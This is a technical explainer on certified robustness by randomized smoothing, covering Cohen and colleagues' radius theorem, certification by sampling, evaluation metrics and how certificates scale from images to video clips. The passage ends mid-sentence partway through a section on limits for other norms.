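# Certified robustness by randomized smoothing for video and other high-dimensional inputs

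## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose predictions come with a mathematical guarantee. It runs an ordinary trained classifier on many copies of an input, each with fresh random noise, and returns the class predicted most often. The share of copies assigned to that class determines a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the prediction. Researchers developed the method on still images. A video clip contains tens to hundreds of times more values than a small image, which affects what the distance means, how accurate the classifier is on noisy copies, and how long it takes to classify them all.

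### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Neural networks can fail on inputs that look unchanged to a person. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) formally defines an adversarial example for an input x as a second input x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε but f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f is the classifier, d is a distance measure and ε is a small number. In the best-known case, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a network classify it as a gibbon. Other perturbations are visible but harmless to a person's reading of the image, such as a few stickers on a stop sign that any driver can still read.

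Someone who knows a network's weights can find such changes with little computation. The fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error responds to each pixel value and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the error. Anderson and colleagues note that an adversarial example for one network often fools others trained on the same data, so hiding the weights gives only partial protection.

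Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence, generates attacks during training and teaches the network to resist them. Such a defence can do well in tests, but tests cover only the attacks that were tried. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) cite several published defences that stronger attacks later broke. A certified defence instead proves that the prediction stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set, including any that future attacks might produce.

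Such proofs are hard to get for a large network. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, exact verification methods, which search for a counterexample or establish that none exists, had not gone beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods, which may fail to certify a safe input, worked on larger networks, but none could handle a network good enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because it only counts the network's outputs and doesn't analyse its interior.

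### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the trained network f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f picks most often when Gaussian noise falls independently on every value of the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.25, a typical pixel value changes by about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the noise is clearly visible.

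Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most likely class under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squares of all the changes) is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, with Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The distance R is the certified radius. It grows with the noise level and with the margin of the vote, but in practice more noise narrows the margin because it makes f's predictions less consistent.

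Before this theorem, Lecuyer and colleagues had derived a smaller radius from differential privacy, under the name PixelDP, and Li and colleagues had used information theory to derive one somewhat larger than PixelDP's. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, but it ranks the worst-case analysis that Cohen and colleagues used as the best-performing of these approaches.

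Most implementations simplify the formula. The runner-up cannot have more than the probability left over, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, and because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the expression collapses to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short formula gives a smaller radius than the two-probability formula when many classes share the remaining votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that its radius is never larger, and that it certifies nothing once p_A falls to one half. For example, with σ = 0.5, a top class with 45% of the vote and a runner-up with 10%, the two-probability formula certifies a radius of about 0.29, while the short formula certifies none.

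### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B, and a fixed perturbation δ. We know that f returns A with probability at least p_A when the noise is centred on x, and we want to show that f still returns A more than half the time when the noise is centred on x + δ. We know nothing else about f, so we consider the worst function that satisfies the first condition, the one with the lowest probability of returning A when the noise is centred on x + δ.

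The worst-case base classifier f returns A at points that are likely under the noise around the original input and unlikely under the noise around the perturbed input, and B everywhere else. Both noise distributions are Gaussians of equal spread, so the ratio of their likelihoods at a point depends only on how far the point lies along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns A on the near side and B on the far side. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the most powerful statistical test, proves this.

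What remains is a problem in one dimension. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary bell curve of width σ. If a share p_A of it lies on the near side, the boundary must stand at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this exceeds one half exactly as long as the centre has not reached the boundary, that is, while ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 the boundary stands 0.64 away. A perturbation of length 0.3 leaves class A at least 75% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 may bring it down to an even split.

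Directions at right angles to δ do not affect the calculation, so the problem is the same one-dimensional one whether the input has three thousand values or two million. This is why the formula does not include the number of values.

R is also the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues show a base classifier with the same vote shares, such as the half-space classifier, for which g changes its answer. The smoothed version of a real network may well be stable beyond R, but proving it would require more information about the network. If the base classifier is linear, R equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

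### From votes to a certificate

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the certificate rests on sampling. Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY:

1. Run f on a small number n₀ of noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes k for that class.
3. Compute from k and n a lower confidence bound on p_A, one that exceeds the true value with probability at most α.
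4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class may have come first in the small sample partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would bias the bound upward. Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, write as Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1), the α-quantile of a beta distribution. Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

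Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels about 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies of a picture "dog". The lower bound on p_A is then 0.9, and R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. A perturbation of that length could change a single value by 163 grey levels, a hundred values by 16 each, or a thousand values by 5 each. The smoothed classifier still outputs "dog" for any perturbation within this radius, however the attacker distributes the change.

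The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f may remain as fragile as before. With α = 0.001, there is also up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that a certificate is wrong because of sampling error. Even a valid certificate shows only that g's answer is constant within the radius, and that answer may be incorrect. If the network classifies a dog as a wolf in 90% of the noisy copies, "wolf" gets the same radius that "dog" would have received with 90%.

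Certification needs many samples because the radius depends on how close the bound gets to 1, and even a unanimous vote of n samples limits the radius to a finite multiple of σ. Someone who only wants the class can use PREDICT, a routine that needs fewer samples. It tests whether the leading class is significantly ahead of the second and abstains if not. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. These rates are for ordinary images, but an attacker who cannot change g's answer can still push an input to a point where the vote is nearly even, and PREDICT will then abstain much of the time. A variant of the theorem that certifies a margin between the classes could rule this out, but the radius would be smaller.

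The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the certified radius is useful only if f classifies noisy inputs correctly. Most of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies far from its centre. For a 224 × 224 colour image at σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, roughly two hundred times a certified radius of 0.5. A network trained only on clean images has not been trained on inputs this noisy, and Lin and colleagues show that its certified accuracy collapses on both CIFAR-10 (small 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet. The standard remedy is to train f on images with Gaussian noise added at the same σ.

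### Measuring a smoothed classifier

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. The measured value is approximate because it relies on the certificates CERTIFY returns, each of which has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible for small α. The abstention rate is the share of inputs on which the procedure abstains. The average certified radius is the mean over all inputs, with the radius set to zero for every input not classified correctly.

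For example, on a test set of four inputs, the procedure might classify two correctly with radii 0.9 and 0.4, misclassify one with radius 0.7, and abstain on the last. Certified accuracy would then be 50% at radius 0 and 25% at radius 0.5, the abstention rate would be 25%, and the average certified radius would be (0.9 + 0.4)/4, or about 0.33.

The average certified radius is a convenient single number, but it is a poor way to compare models. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier which always answers with the same class can reach an arbitrarily high average, given enough samples. Such a classifier has p_A = 1 everywhere, so every input that belongs to its one class gets the largest radius the samples allow. The paper compares it to a classifier that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9, using two equally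 common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The constant classifier's average is higher with 50 samples per input (0.565 to 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). Because the ranking changes with the number of samples, the average would be especially misleading for video, where experimenters may have to use few samples.

Average certified radius gives a lot of weight to small gains on easy inputs because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. In the standard setting, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with better averages than plain noise training did worse than it on hard inputs. Of ten conference papers that claimed a new best result with a customised model, seven based the claim on the average alone. Certified accuracy at several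 stated radii is a safer measure.

### Where image results stand

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified top-1 accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (127/255), using σ = 0.25. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67%. Random guessing would score 0.1%. Larger radii required more noise, and accuracy fell sharply. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%.

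*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reported the largest gain since then, without changing the theorem. It built the base classifier from two existing models: a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, and a strong ordinary classifier. Each noisy copy passes once through the diffusion model and then through the classifier, and CERTIFY counts the votes as before. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose by 22 points to 71.1%, and the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy rose to 82.8%. The test samples were small, with 500 images in 2019 and 1,000 in 2022, but the 22-point gap is far outside sampling error. The models were much larger than the 2019 network and were trained on extra data, so the gain came from better components raising p_A.

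| ImageNet certified accuracy (%) at ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, dual smoothing, one system for all radii | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

Denoising helps most at small radii. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, their denoising method certified 13.1% at a radius of 3.0, where σ has to be large, while an earlier method with purpose-trained networks certified 23.4%.

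Later work has mostly refined this method or reduced the computation it needs. *DensePure* (2022) runs the full denoising process several times per noisy copy and takes a majority vote, for an average gain of 7% on ImageNet. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report that this can take up to 52 minutes for one image. Their model denoises and classifies in a single network. They claim 5.3% more certified accuracy than Carlini and colleagues on average, and up to 11.6% more at the larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation at inference.

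Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, address a different weakness, the use of a single noise level σ for all inputs. One smoothed classifier picks a noise level for each image, a second classifies the image at that level, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On ImageNet, this improves certified accuracy over an earlier adaptive-noise method by a relative 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5; the first gain is a rise from 55.8% to 60.6%. In the same experiments, the plain denoising approach with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2.0, where the dual system certified 17.0%.

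Diffusion models still lead on ImageNet as of the 2026 papers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion pipelines and outperforms every other entry in its comparison except those pipelines. Lin and colleagues claim stronger certificates than standard smoothing with a fraction of the computation. They replace the noisy runs with a linear approximation of the network around the input, which they justify for small noise. Smoothing noise is too large for that justification to apply, so their radii are less well justified than radii computed from counted votes.

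### How a video network takes its input

Videos vary in length, but most networks need an input of fixed size, so researchers usually cut each video into short clips of consecutive frames, often 16 per clip. Many video networks process a clip with 3D convolutions. An ordinary image network slides small filters over the height and width of a picture. A 3D filter also spans a few frames and slides along the time axis, so it can respond to motion as well as shape.

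*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022), one of the few published attempts to certify video classifiers by smoothing, uses a 3D ResNeXt-101 network for UCF-101, a collection of human-action videos in 101 classes. The network splits each video into non-overlapping clips of 16 frames, computes class scores for each clip, and returns the class with the highest average score across clips. A ten-second video at 25 frames per second would give 15 full clips, with ten frames left over.

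Because the theorem holds for any base classifier f, f can be either the network applied to one clip or the entire routine of cutting the video into clips, scoring them and averaging the scores. The noise, the radius and the attacker's budget cover all of f's input, which is 16 frames in the first case and every frame of the video in the second. This choice also determines the input dimension d, the number of values in the input, which is the number of frames × height × width × 3 colour channels.

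| Input | Frames × height × width × colours | Input dimension d | Relative to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 1 × 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 1 |
| ImageNet-size image | 1 × 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 49 |
| Clip of 16 frames | 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 | 602,112 | 196 |
| Sub-video of 64 frames | 64 × 112 × 112 × 3 | 2,408,448 | 784 |

The frames here measure 112 × 112, a common size for 3D networks and a quarter of the area of an ImageNet picture. A 16-frame clip is only four times as large as the ImageNet pictures on which smoothing already works, and a sub-video of four clips is sixteen times as large. At σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9, all four rows of the table have the same certified radius of 0.64, but in the last row that radius limits the total perturbation across 64 frames.

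## What an ℓ2 radius means as frames and pixels are added

The formula for the certified radius R doesn't include the input dimension, so a photograph and a long video get the same R at equal σ and p_A. Cohen and colleagues raise the concern that certifying a fixed ℓ2 radius is "less impressive" for a 224 × 224 image than for a 56 × 56 one, and the concern is greater for video. One can calculate how much an attacker can do with a given R, but the R a classifier can reach on a longer or higher-resolution input depends mostly on what the extra frames and pixels contain.

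### One budget for all the frames

If δ_t is the change an attacker makes to frame t, the whole perturbation stays inside the certified radius as long as

‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² < R².

An attacker can put the entire budget into one frame, which then changes by almost R. An even split over T frames leaves R/√T for each. With R = 0.5, that is 0.125 per frame over 16 frames, 0.0625 over 64 and about 0.044 over 128. For any split, the total is the square root of the sum of the squared per-frame changes, so a change of length 0.3 to one frame and 0.4 to another also uses up a radius of 0.5.

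A clip with R = 0.5 has the same guarantee as a photograph with R = 0.5 against an attacker who alters a single frame. The guarantee is weaker if the attacker alters every frame, and it weakens further as the clip gets longer. Many realistic attacks alter every frame. For example, a sticker on a stop sign appears in every frame that shows the sign. Suppose the sticker changes 100 values by 12.75 grey levels each, which gives an ℓ2 length of 0.5 in one frame. If a fixed camera films the sign for ten seconds at 25 frames per second, the sticker appears in 250 frames and the total length is 0.5 × √250, or about 7.9.

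The budget divides over the pixel values within a frame in the same way. The table below compares the four inputs from the previous section. Its third column gives the ℓ2 length of brightening every value by one grey level out of 255, a change nobody would notice.

| Input | Input dimension d | Length of a one-level brightening | R = 0.5 split over all values (grey levels each) | Typical noise length at σ = 0.25 |
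|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 14 |
| ImageNet-size image | 150,528 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 97 |
| Clip of 16 frames | 602,112 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 194 |
| Sub-video of 64 frames | 2,408,448 | 6.1 | 0.08 | 388 |

A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform brightening of two levels on a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one level on the 16-frame clip. The classifier may well handle a one-level brightening of the clip correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, as the fourth column does, is also the standard way to convert it into an ℓ∞ radius.

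Values in ordinary 8-bit video can change only by whole grey levels, so an attacker limited to R = 0.5 can change about 16,000 values by one level each. That is more values than a CIFAR-10 image contains. It is 11% of the values in the ImageNet-size picture, 2.7% of those in the clip and 0.7% of those in the sub-video.

### Noise hundreds of times longer than the radius

The last column of the table gives the typical length of the noise, σ√d. For the 16-frame clip at σ = 0.25, this is about 194, or 388 times a certified radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest the intuition that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

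The radius R should be compared with σ. The typical length of the noise, σ√d ≈ 194, has no bearing on the strength of the guarantee. The network keeps its answer under random changes of that length, but these have only a tiny part of their length along any given direction, whereas an attacker can put the whole perturbation along one. As in the proof of the theorem, only the noise along the attacker's direction counts, and a perturbation of length 0.5 equals two standard deviations of that noise.

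The sampling limit on R is also a multiple of σ, about 3.8σ for a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies at α = 0.001. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, regardless of how many frames the video has or how easy it is to classify. A much larger radius requires a larger σ, so extra frames can make one possible only if they let the classifier work under more noise.

### More pixels can carry more noise

For still images, Cohen and colleagues argue that extra resolution helps. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise only in the larger version. Neighbouring pixels there carry nearly the same content with independent noise, so a viewer who takes in a whole patch averages out much of the noise.

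Their appendix proves this. Two images form a high- and low-resolution pair if averaging every 2 × 2 block of pixels in the larger one produces the smaller one. Given a smoothed classifier for small images with base classifier f′ and noise level σ′, we can construct one for large images whose base classifier averages each 2 × 2 block and then applies f′, and whose noise level is 2σ′. The average of four independent noise values with standard deviation 2σ′ has standard deviation 2σ′/√4 = σ′. So f′ receives noisy small images with the same distribution as before, and p_A does not change. The certified radius is therefore 2σ′Φ⁻¹(p_A), twice the radius for the small image.

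The large image has four times as many values and twice the radius, so R/√d is unchanged. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 applies the construction twice, which multiplies the number of values by sixteen and both the noise and the radius by four. Averaging over 2 × 2 blocks shrinks any perturbation to half its length or less, so an attacker needs a perturbation at least twice as long at high resolution to have the same effect on f′, which is consistent with the doubled radius.

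This result guarantees that a sharper version of a picture need not be less robust, per pixel, than the blurrier version. It does not cover tasks that need the added detail, because the classifier in the proof discards it. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) summarises the argument more broadly, as showing that smoothing scales easily to higher-dimensional images because one can raise the noise. The proof supports that only for pairs of images linked by pooling. The survey nonetheless concludes that most research on dimension has been theoretical and that few practical remedies exist.

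### The same calculation for frames

The pooling proof can be extended to time by using frames in place of neighbouring pixels. The extension below is a calculation from the theorem for idealised classifiers, not a published result.

Take a static scene filmed for T frames, and a base classifier that averages the frames into one picture and hands it to an image classifier. Suppose the image classifier reaches a top-class probability p_A at noise level σ₁, which gives a single picture the radius R₁ = σ₁Φ⁻¹(p_A). Averaging T frames divides the noise by √T. The video can therefore carry noise of σ₁√T, and the image classifier still receives noise of σ₁. The certificate for the video is

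R = σ₁√T × Φ⁻¹(p_A) = R₁√T,

and an even split of it leaves R/√T = R₁ for each frame. In a static scene, then, the budget per frame is the same as for one photograph, for any number of frames.

With σ₁ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, a single picture has a radius of 0.32. Sixteen identical frames can carry noise of σ = 1.0 and get a radius of 1.28, which is 0.32 per frame if the perturbation is spread evenly. The standard deviation of that noise equals the full range from black to white, so any one frame would be close to unreadable, but the average of all sixteen is as clean as one picture at σ = 0.25. The full gain is available only if the software keeps noisy values below 0 or above 1, because clipping them distorts the average.

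Getting this benefit requires a larger σ. Suppose the image classifier is linear, so that R equals the true distance to the decision boundary at any noise level. If σ stayed at 0.25 for the sixteen frames, the averaged picture would have noise of only 0.06, and about one noisy copy in seven million would be misclassified. The true radius would still be 1.28, but 100,000 samples are too few to establish a probability so close to 1, so the certified radius would be at most 0.95.

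Most videos are not static. Noise is independent from frame to frame in every video, but the content that identifies the class may appear in only some frames, or may look different in each. Let T_eff be the number of effectively independent looks at the same content, meaning the number of identical frames that would give the classifier the same tolerance for noise. Then the tolerated noise is σ₁√T_eff, the radius is R₁√T_eff, and an even split over the T frames of the clip leaves

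R/√T = R₁√(T_eff/T).

A brief event, such as a ball leaving a pitcher's hand, might be visible in only two of 16 frames. A classifier that finds those two frames and averages them has T_eff = 2. One that averages all 16 frames reduces the noise by a factor of 4, but it also reduces the contrast of the event by a factor of 8, because 14 of the frames do not show it. If accuracy depends on the ratio of contrast to noise, this classifier tolerates only half as much noise as one that looks at a single frame of the event, so its T_eff is 1/4. In general, averaging T frames when k of them show the event gives T_eff = k²/T, which falls as frames without the event are added.

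| 16-frame clip, with σ₁ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9 | T_eff | Tolerated σ | R | R split over 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static scene, classifier averages all frames | 16 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Event in two frames, classifier averages those two | 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Event in one frame, classifier uses that one | 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Event in two frames, classifier averages all 16 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

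The last column is pessimistic for the brief event. The classifier uses only two frames, so changes to the other fourteen have no effect. An attacker who splits the full 0.45 evenly between the two frames that matter can change each by 0.32, the same as the budget for a single photograph. This classifier would therefore withstand a change of just under 0.32 in all 16 frames, with a total length of nearly 1.28. The certified radius is only 0.45 because it is computed from p_A alone and has to be the same in every direction, including directions that don't affect the network's output. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case, a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere but whose certified radius at one point is arbitrarily small. A small radius on a video is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is fragile.

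Motion makes T_eff harder to predict. A moving object falls on different pixels in successive frames, so averaging the frames blurs it, and a network has to align the noisy frames before combining them. Some classes also depend on the order of the frames. A clip of a door opening has the same average frame as the clip played backwards, so a classifier that averages first cannot tell opening from closing. Doubling the frame rate gives about twice as many views of the same event, but lengthening the clip with unrelated footage raises T without raising T_eff, and may lower it.

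One can measure T_eff without a theory of the clip's content by finding the noise level σ_T at which the video classifier reaches a chosen p_A on the clip, and the level σ₁ at which a single-frame classifier reaches the same p_A. T_eff for that clip and pair of networks is then (σ_T/σ₁)².

### Resized images and harder datasets

Two papers from 2020 tested how image resolution affects certificates, though neither used video. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels. They increased σ in proportion to the side length, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and scaled the perturbations used in adversarial training by the same factors. They plotted certified accuracy against the certified radius divided by √d. The curves for the three sizes were similar,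 so at equal accuracy the ℓ2 radius at 64 × 64 was about twice that at 32 × 32.

Part of this agreement comes from the set-up. Each curve falls to zero at a fixed multiple of σ, the sampling limit described earlier, and σ/√d was the same for all three sizes, so the curves had to end at about the same place. The experiment's added finding is that accuracy held roughly steady while the noise doubled. Enlarging a picture adds pixels but no information, so these pictures are the spatial counterpart of the static scene. The trained network got about the benefit that the pooling proof predicts, without being explicitly set up to average neighbouring pixels.

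Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, instead shrank the CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels. They added noise at the reduced size, then enlarged the result to 32 × 32 by repeating pixels so that they could use the same 110-layer architecture throughout. They trained a separate network for each size and noise level and certified 500 test images with 100,000 samples each. At a fixed σ of 0.12, both the top-class probability and the ℓ2 radius rose with resolution.

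Kumar and colleagues tried noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and their appendix also lists the settings that failed. The highest level at which they could certify the median image was 0.12 at 8 × 8, 0.25 at 16 × 16 and 0.5 at 32 × 32. Tolerance for noise doubled each time the side doubled, as we would expect from pooling. The match is coarse, because the levels they tried were about a factor of two apart. Shrinking an image also destroys detail, so some of the advantage of the 32 × 32 images may come from their extra detail rather than from averaging.

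Kumar and colleagues call this an "artificial scenario". People usually collect high-resolution data for tasks that low-resolution data cannot support, so in practice the extra pixels are not redundant. To test what happens when the task also changes, they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, using Cohen and colleagues' released ImageNet certificates. The certified radius did not rise substantially, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

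Each cell gives the accuracies published by Cohen and colleagues, first for ImageNet and then for CIFAR-10.

| Certified accuracy (%), ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 / 77 | 49 / 42 | 0 / 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57 / 66 | 46 / 43 | 37 / 22 |
| σ = 1.0 | 44 / 47 | 38 / 34 | 33 / 22 |

At σ = 0.25, the median certified radius is just under 0.5 on ImageNet and about 0.4 on CIFAR-10, the latter interpolated from published radii. Spread evenly over all pixel values, these radii allow a change of about 0.3 grey levels per value on ImageNet and 1.8 on CIFAR-10. The allowed change per value is therefore five to six times smaller on ImageNet. It would have been seven times smaller if the extra pixels had not increased the radius.

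Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 on ImageNet cut the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy from 67% to 44%, which suggests that the extra pixels were not fully redundant. If they had been, ImageNet classifiers would tolerate seven times as much noise (the square root of 49), and the same increase would be like raising σ from 0.04 to 0.14 on small pictures, a range in which CIFAR-10 accuracy is still high (83% at σ = 0.12). The table does show one sign of extra tolerance, which is that at σ = 0.5 about 65% of the ImageNet pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right keep their certificate out to a radius of 1.0, compared with a third for CIFAR-10. None of these comparisons isolates resolution, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, and the two networks differ. They are still closer to video than resized thumbnails are, because researchers mostly use longer clips for actions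 that take longer to recognise. It would be surprising if T_eff grew as fast as T on such data.

Shrinking the input inside the base classifier is a practical version of the pooling proof. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) applied smoothing to a network that labels every pixel in 1024 × 2048 street scenes. The network could work on a reduced copy of the scene for speed, or on several scales with the results averaged, and the paper treats the choice of scale as a trade-off. The smoothed model's accuracy stayed close to the base model's and sometimes exceeded it, though the smoothed model abstained on some pixels. When noise is added before the shrinking, averaging removes part of it and the certificate covers changes to the full-size picture. The certificate directly covers only changes to the small picture if the noise is added afterwards.

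### Comparing a video's radius with an image's

Suppose a classifier for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels has a certified radius of R = 0.5, and a classifier for clips of 16 frames at 112 × 112 has R = 1.0. By total radius, the clip classifier is twice as robust. If the radius is split evenly over frames, the clip classifier has 0.25 per frame, half as much as the photograph classifier. If it is split evenly over pixel values, the two are equal, because the clip has four times as many values and twice the radius. All three comparisons are correct, but they apply to different attacks. The total is appropriate for tampering with a single frame, the per-frame figure for a sticker or overlay that stays in view throughout, and the per-value figure for faint noise over everything.

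For every network and dataset, the radius follows from σ and p_A, the split over frames is arithmetic, and the doubling under 2 × 2 pooling is proven. However, a classifier is not guaranteed to keep its p_A as σ rises. Whether it does depends on how often evidence repeats in the footage and how well the network uses the repetition. A low measured T_eff alone does not show which of these is responsible. On the same sixteen frames of the brief event above, T_eff was 2 with one classifier and 1/4 with another. If a better-trained network raises T_eff, the earlier shortfall came from the network.

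Two ℓ2 radii can be compared directly only if they are in the same units. Image networks usually standardise their input by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. Cohen and colleagues added noise before this step so that their radii would refer to ordinary pixel values. To compare their results with older methods, they had to standardise first, and they warn that those CIFAR-10 radii are not comparable with the others in the paper. If the standard deviation of each channel is 0.25, a radius of 0.5 in standardised units is only 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1.

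## Proved limits for other norms and other noise

Many attacks on image networks can change every value in the input but limit the largest change to any one value, which the ℓ∞ norm measures. Blum and colleagues call this the most standard way to define an adversarial example, with 8 and 16 grey levels as commonly studied sizes. An ℓ∞ guarantee would suit video because a guarantee of 8 grey levels covers a change of up to 8 levels to every value in every frame, however long the clip. Gaussian smoothing gives only weak ℓ∞ guarantees for large inputs, and several theorems show that other noise cannot do much better if the certificate uses only the vote shares.

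### Converting an ℓ2 radius into an ℓ∞ radius

If an attacker changes each of d values by at most ε, the whole change has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. It reaches that length when every value changes by the full ε. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore also certifies the ℓ∞ radius

ε = R/√d.

The table applies this to the four inputs from the earlier sections. The last column is calculated for the best possible case, in which the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label. At α = 0.001, this gives R ≈ 3.8σ.

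| Input | ε for R = 1 (grey levels) | R needed for ε = 8 grey levels | Smallest σ that could give this R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-size image | 0.66 | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Clip of 16 frames | 0.33 | 24.3 | 6.4 |
| Sub-video of 64 frames | 0.16 | 48.7 | 12.8 |

For the 16-frame clip, the noise would need a standard deviation more than six times the range from black to white, and the base classifier would still have to classify nearly every noisy copy correctly.

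The conversion works well on small images. Blum and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 2 grey levels, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.12 and adversarial training, they reached a certified accuracy of 62.6% and a clean accuracy of 78.8%. An earlier smoothed classifier certified in the same way reached 60.8%, and five other certified methods in their comparison reached between 45.9% and 54.0%. On a 16-frame clip, the same two grey levels require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, and therefore a σ of at least 1.6.

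With Gaussian noise and no information beyond p_A, the largest ℓ∞ radius that can be certified is R/√d. The worst-case base classifier has a flat boundary at distance R, which can have any orientation. If the boundary is perpendicular to the direction of uniform brightening, raising every value by R/√d reaches it. Certifying a larger ℓ∞ radius requires different noise or more information about the classifier.

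### Independent noise of any shape

When Cohen and colleagues published the Gaussian theorem, they suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. For ℓ∞, one might try uniform noise over a cube, since the allowed ℓ∞ changes also form a cube.

Kumar and colleagues proved a limit for a wide class of such alternatives. They assume that the noise falls independently on every value, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution and standard deviation σ. Their result covers all ℓp norms, in which p = 2 gives the ordinary length and larger p puts more weight on the largest changes. If p_A is at least one half, the largest ℓp radius that anyone can certify from p_A and p_B is at most

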